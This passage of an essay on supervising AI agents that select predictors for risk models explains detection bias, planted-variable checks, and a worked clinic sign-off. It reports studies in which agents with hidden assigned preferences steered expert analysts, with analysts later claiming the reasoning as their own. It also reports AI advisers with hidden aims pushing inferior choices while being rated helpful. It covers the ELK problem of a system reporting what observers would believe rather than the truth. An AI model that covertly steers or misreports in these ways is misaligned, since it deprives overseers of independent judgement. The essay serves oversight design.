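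Ten runs of each version will expose an agent that usually fails, but showing that the failure rate is probably below 10% takes about 35 runs without a failure. A vaguer description, such as "programme member", is also worth testing because real data dictionaries are often no clearer. The agent should respond by asking what the programme does.

Telling the agent how the data were collected may help, as describing the setting did in the child-welfare task, but nobody seems to have tested this for detection bias. Detection bias is also harder to correct. The child-welfare agent only had to choose the right training records to account for past investigations, but no choice of records can reveal cases that doctors missed. The agent should therefore sometimes answer that the data can't settle the question. A system like FAMOSE can't give that answer, because each round can end only with a new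 variable or without one.

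## Give overseers the means to reject a recommendation

If an agent can only add a variable or leave it out, a person has to recognise when the data can't settle the question. That person usually reads the agent's recommendation and its reasons first, and it is hard to judge a recommendation independently after reading a good case for it.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

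*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of this problem. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the use of statistics to estimate what an action changes) analysed data with an AI coding agent. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end its advisory service for members. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% but hadn't defined productivity.

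The analysts had to make four decisions about method to reach their recommendation. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and could switch sides if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know it had been assigned a side. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and the figures for each decision come from a Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

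| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Compare changes over time, or adjust for differences between farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Across the four decisions, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest on the outcome measure, but with so few analysts, the differences between decisions may be due to chance. An agent building a stroke model also chooses an outcome measure when it decides to predict diagnoses instead of deaths, and that choice determines whether uneven detection can distort the model.

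When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An overseer's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that the overseer judged independently. The same thing happens without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed manipulated listing prices as closely as students' did, though the estate agents largely denied that the prices had influenced them.

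Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent spoke. According to 新智元, these analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it. Analysts rarely took a side beforehand because the agent generally spoke first. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that in 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

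The trial's most important limit is that neither option was wrong, so the 86% isn't an error rate. An analyst with no preference between two sound measures loses little by taking the agent's. The agent's preference settled most of the analysis, but the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a mistake. The trial also used one task with synthetic data, analysts who were new to farming, and an agent instructed to take sides. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 percentage points) and not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the four earlier preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

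Other studies did include worse options. In one experiment with 233 people, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), some AI advisers had a hidden aim to promote an inferior choice. Those advisers raised the odds that participants preferred it by roughly 5 to 8 times, and most participants still called them helpful. But the participants were choosing things like fitness trackers, which requires none of the skills of a statistical review.

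The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Ma and colleagues studied 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). Those who delegated more of a data-science task finished more of it but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's output. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial, possibly because expertise helps people notice errors and the agent's options contained none. With fifty people, the trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

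None of this is a good reason to ban agents. Of the 11 analysts in the trial who chose to work without the agent, six made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The gap is large, though the agent may not explain all of it because the two groups weren't randomised.

Asking a second copy of the agent to review the first is a weak safeguard. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, so a second copy will probably agree with the first whether or not the choice is good.

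### Checking a model that is usually right

Most of an agent's recommended predictors may be sound, which makes the bad ones harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from an older version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

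Reading both arguments brought no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. Suppose, for example, that the model is right on 75 of 100 questions. If reading both arguments helps people avoid three of its 25 errors but also leads them to reject three of its 75 correct answers, their total score stays the same.

That could still be a good trade for an overseer of predictors, because wrongly doubting a sound predictor usually leads to an extra test, while accepting a bad one can direct examinations to the wrong patients for years. It therefore makes sense to ask the agent for the strongest argument that a predictor reflects detection, and for the record or test that would show it.

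In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who looks up "sinusitis and stroke" could also become more confident, because they will find something about inflammation. Finding out which patients with blocked sinuses get diagnosed would be more useful.

An overseer's rate of correct decisions can also overstate their ability to catch bad predictors. If 18 of 20 recommended predictors are sound, someone who approves all 20 is right 90% of the time but catches neither of the bad ones. The organisation can test this ability by slipping in a variable it knows is misleading, as in the planted-variable test for agents. It must remove the variable before anyone uses the model.

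### A plausible story is weak evidence

People can find a biological reason for almost any predictor. For sinusitis and stroke, the reason could be inflammation. If sinusitis had instead predicted *fewer* strokes, someone could have pointed out that people with sinusitis see doctors more often and so get their blood pressure treated. The overseer learns very little from an explanation when the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

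Suppose an overseer thinks a predictor is equally likely to reflect the disease or its detection. A knowledgeable person can find a good biological story for, say, 95% of predictors that reflect disease and 85% of those that reflect detection. Hearing such a story should then raise the overseer's confidence that the predictor reflects disease only from 50% to 53%, since 95/(95 + 85) is 0.53. But if the association persists with a hard outcome for 80% of predictors that reflect disease and 20% of those that reflect detection, seeing it persist should raise that confidence from 50% to 80%.

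An AI agent makes the problem worse because it can write a fluent explanation in seconds for whichever variable the score selected. An overseer can test whether these explanations are informative by giving the agent, in a fresh session, a list of predictors with half of the directions reversed and asking it to explain each association. If a doctor who hasn't seen the results can't tell which explanations go with the true directions, the explanations shouldn't count towards approval.

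An explanation is still useful if it leads to a prediction that could fail. If inflammation from sinusitis causes strokes, the risk should be highest soon after an infection, and deaths from stroke should rise as well as diagnoses. If the sinusitis code only marks people who go to the doctor, a code for ingrown toenails should predict stroke diagnoses about as well as the sinusitis code does. The overseer can ask the developer to check all of these predictions.

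### What observers would record and what is true

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem in AI safety. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the people would still see a diamond, though the system might have information that it was gone. The problem is how to train the system to report that information.

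The obvious method, asking questions about the diamond and rewarding the answers that people judge correct, doesn't ensure that a system reports whether the diamond is there. The system could earn the same reward on those examples by reporting what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two strategies give different answers only when people are mistaken, and people would then reward the wrong answer.

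In the hypothetical clinics, the doctors' diagnoses play the same role as the camera picture. When models are scored on those diagnoses, one that predicts what doctors will record does as well as one that predicts illness if the doctors miss nobody, and better if they miss cases. More labels from the same observers don't help in either problem, so an overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what those observers noticed.

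The comparison is limited because Christiano and colleagues assume that the system may have the correct information and fail to report it. A risk model fitted to the clinic's file may have no information about the missed patients at all, in which case better questions wouldn't help. Language models are an intermediate case. Their training data often includes text about detection bias, so asking about it directly may lead the agent to mention a problem it would otherwise leave out, but that general knowledge doesn't include how many cases this clinic missed.

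The clinic's problem can arise without any intent to deceive. A simple regression with two columns of data gives visits too much weight, whereas researchers worry that an advanced system might choose actions that make the camera picture look good, perhaps knowing that the picture is false. Training an agent to be honest is therefore not enough, because an honest agent can sincerely recommend the visit count. But the clinic's problem is easier to solve, since a doctor can examine the patients.

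### What an overseer needs

| What to provide | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The recording history of the outcome and each predictor | Both come from the same act of looking |
| Effort data, including searches that found nothing | A group has more cases only because people searched it more |
| Cases that nobody selected on suspicion | The model works only for people whom doctors chose to examine |
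| The predictors that the agent tried and rejected | A respectable-looking variable has replaced a suspicious one |
| A baseline model with process variables only | Most of the accuracy is available without any measurements |
| Someone who knows the field practice | Staff don't do what the manual or data dictionary describes |
| A judgement written before seeing the agent's | The overseer adopts the agent's view and remembers it as their own |
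| Authority to order random checks | The existing records can't answer the question |

Ordinary checks on an agent's work don't cover most of this list. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, advises anyone who hands data analysis to an agent to find out which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible. These checks are sensible, but the clinic's risk ratio of 4 would pass them all, since rerunning the code would give 4 again.

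The person who knows the field practice should be someone who records the data, such as a ward nurse, a coding clerk or an inspector. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the people probably succeeded partly because they had information that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Knowing how one clinic fills in its forms should remain an advantage for longer than most knowledge, because it may not be written down anywhere.

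The overseer should give their written judgement to a colleague before opening the agent's report. Like the analysts who switched sides, the overseer may still change their mind, and sometimes should. But the colleague will see the change and can ask what prompted it. "The nurse told me that everyone gets this test" is a good reason. If the overseer can only repeat the agent's argument, the question should stay open.

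The overseer also needs the power to stop the model. A predictor that nobody has reviewed should stay out of the model by default, because otherwise a busy overseer approves it by doing nothing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a similar rule for companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could.

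Bodkin and colleagues haven't shown that these audits work, but they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. To adapt this idea, an overseer could explain from memory, before signing, how a case gets into the records and what happens to a case that nobody finds.

### A sign-off for "number of clinic visits"

Suppose the clinic wants a model to choose which undiagnosed patients to invite for an examination. Its medical director has to approve the predictors an agent recommends.

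Before opening the agent's report, the director writes down the target (having the illness, diagnosed or not) and the predictors that seem likely, such as age and family history. The director also writes a rule for any variable that depends on how often people visit the clinic. Among people the clinic examines regardless of how often they visit, the variable must be associated with at least 1.5 times the risk, because a smaller difference wouldn't justify inviting one group first.

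The agent ranks the number of visits first, with a risk ratio of 4. It explains that people often see a doctor about vague symptoms before they get a diagnosis. This explanation is quite possible, so the director looks for evidence that could disprove it.

1. **Recording history.** A diagnosis exists only if a patient came in and had a blood test. The visit count and the outcome therefore share an act of looking, and an untested patient counts as healthy.
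2. **Field practice.** A nurse explains that the clinic adds this test whenever it takes blood for any reason. As far as the nurse knows, doctors rarely order it on suspicion.
3. **Effort data.** Frequent visitors had 4,000 tests and rare visitors had 1,000, and 5% were positive in both groups. If the nurse is right about why people get tested, the extra tests explain the extra cases.
4. **Baseline.** Visits alone give an AUC of 0.65, and the agent's full model gives 0.68.
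5. **Rejected predictors.** The log shows that the agent also tried the numbers of prescriptions and vaccinations. Each did almost as well as visits, and the agent dropped them because they added nothing to the visit count. If the director struck out only the visit count, they would probably come back.

The evidence suggests that frequent visitors have more diagnoses because their illness is detected more often, but much of that evidence depends on one nurse's account. The director keeps the model out of use and orders a check of 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare visitors, chosen at random, who all agree to take part. Doctors find the illness in 49 of the frequent visitors and 51 of the rare ones, a ratio of 0.96. The 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 1.41, entirely below 1.5. A diagnosis was already on file for 39 of the 49 frequent visitors with the illness, but for only 10 of the 51 rare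 visitors with it.

The director rejects using the visit count and its stand-ins to choose whom to invite. The developer then refits the model without them and tests it on the 2,000 people from the random check. The sign-off records the purpose, the evidence and the rule, so a successor can see what would justify a different decision.

| Different evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The random check finds 40 and 10 cases (ratio 4.0, interval 2.0 to 8.0) | Keep the visit count |
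| It finds 60 and 40 cases (ratio 1.5, interval 1.0 to 2.2) | Leave the visit count out for now and examine more people |
| Many of the rare visitors refuse the examination | Try to reach them, and don't treat the ratio as settled |
| The nurse is wrong, and doctors test rare visitors only on suspicion | Disregard the share of positive tests and rely on the random check |
| The clinic only wants to forecast how many diagnoses it will record next month | Accept the visit count for that purpose while testing habits stay the same |

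### What to keep when resources are short

The items take very different amounts of work. Writing down a judgement takes a few minutes, and talking to a nurse takes perhaps an hour. A log of rejected predictors takes almost no effort if the developer sets it up before the agent starts, but may be impossible to recover afterwards. The baseline takes an analyst a few hours. The random check takes by far the most work, with 2,000 examinations in this example.

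A random check can offset part of its expense by finding missed cases. In the clinic that misses cases, 250 of the 9,750 patients without a diagnosis are ill. Examining 1,000 of these patients at random would find about 26 cases. Examining 1,000 frequent visitors instead, as the agent's model recommends, would find about 10, because doctors have already diagnosed most of the ill people in that group. The random check would also show what was wrong with the model. In a clinic that misses nobody, neither approach would find any new cases, so nothing would offset the expense of the check.

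An overseer with only a day should keep the written judgement, the recording history, the conversation with someone who does the recording, and the log. With these, the overseer can find the most common problem, which is a predictor and an outcome that depend on the same act of looking. The number of tests in each group is worth adding if the clinic already has it. The process-only baseline is the first to drop, because it can't distinguish uneven detection from doctors' justified suspicion.

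Overseers should keep the authority to order a random check even when there is no money for one this year. If the records don't show whether a predictor reflects data collection or the thing being predicted, an overseer with this authority can approve a limited use, such as a staffing forecast, and make any wider use depend on a check. Otherwise, the overseer has to either approve the predictor anyway or reject it for good. If there is only enough money for a small check, it should cover the people who would be examined last under the model, because missed cases among them would do the most to change the decision.

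Agents can also recommend predictors faster than anyone can review them. Reviewing 30 predictors at two hours each would take an overseer 60 hours. Grouping predictors by the act of data collection they may reflect reduces the work, because each group can share one review. The overseer can then review the groups that most influence the model's predictions and a random sample of the rest. If that is still too much work, the developer should ask the agent for a shorter list.
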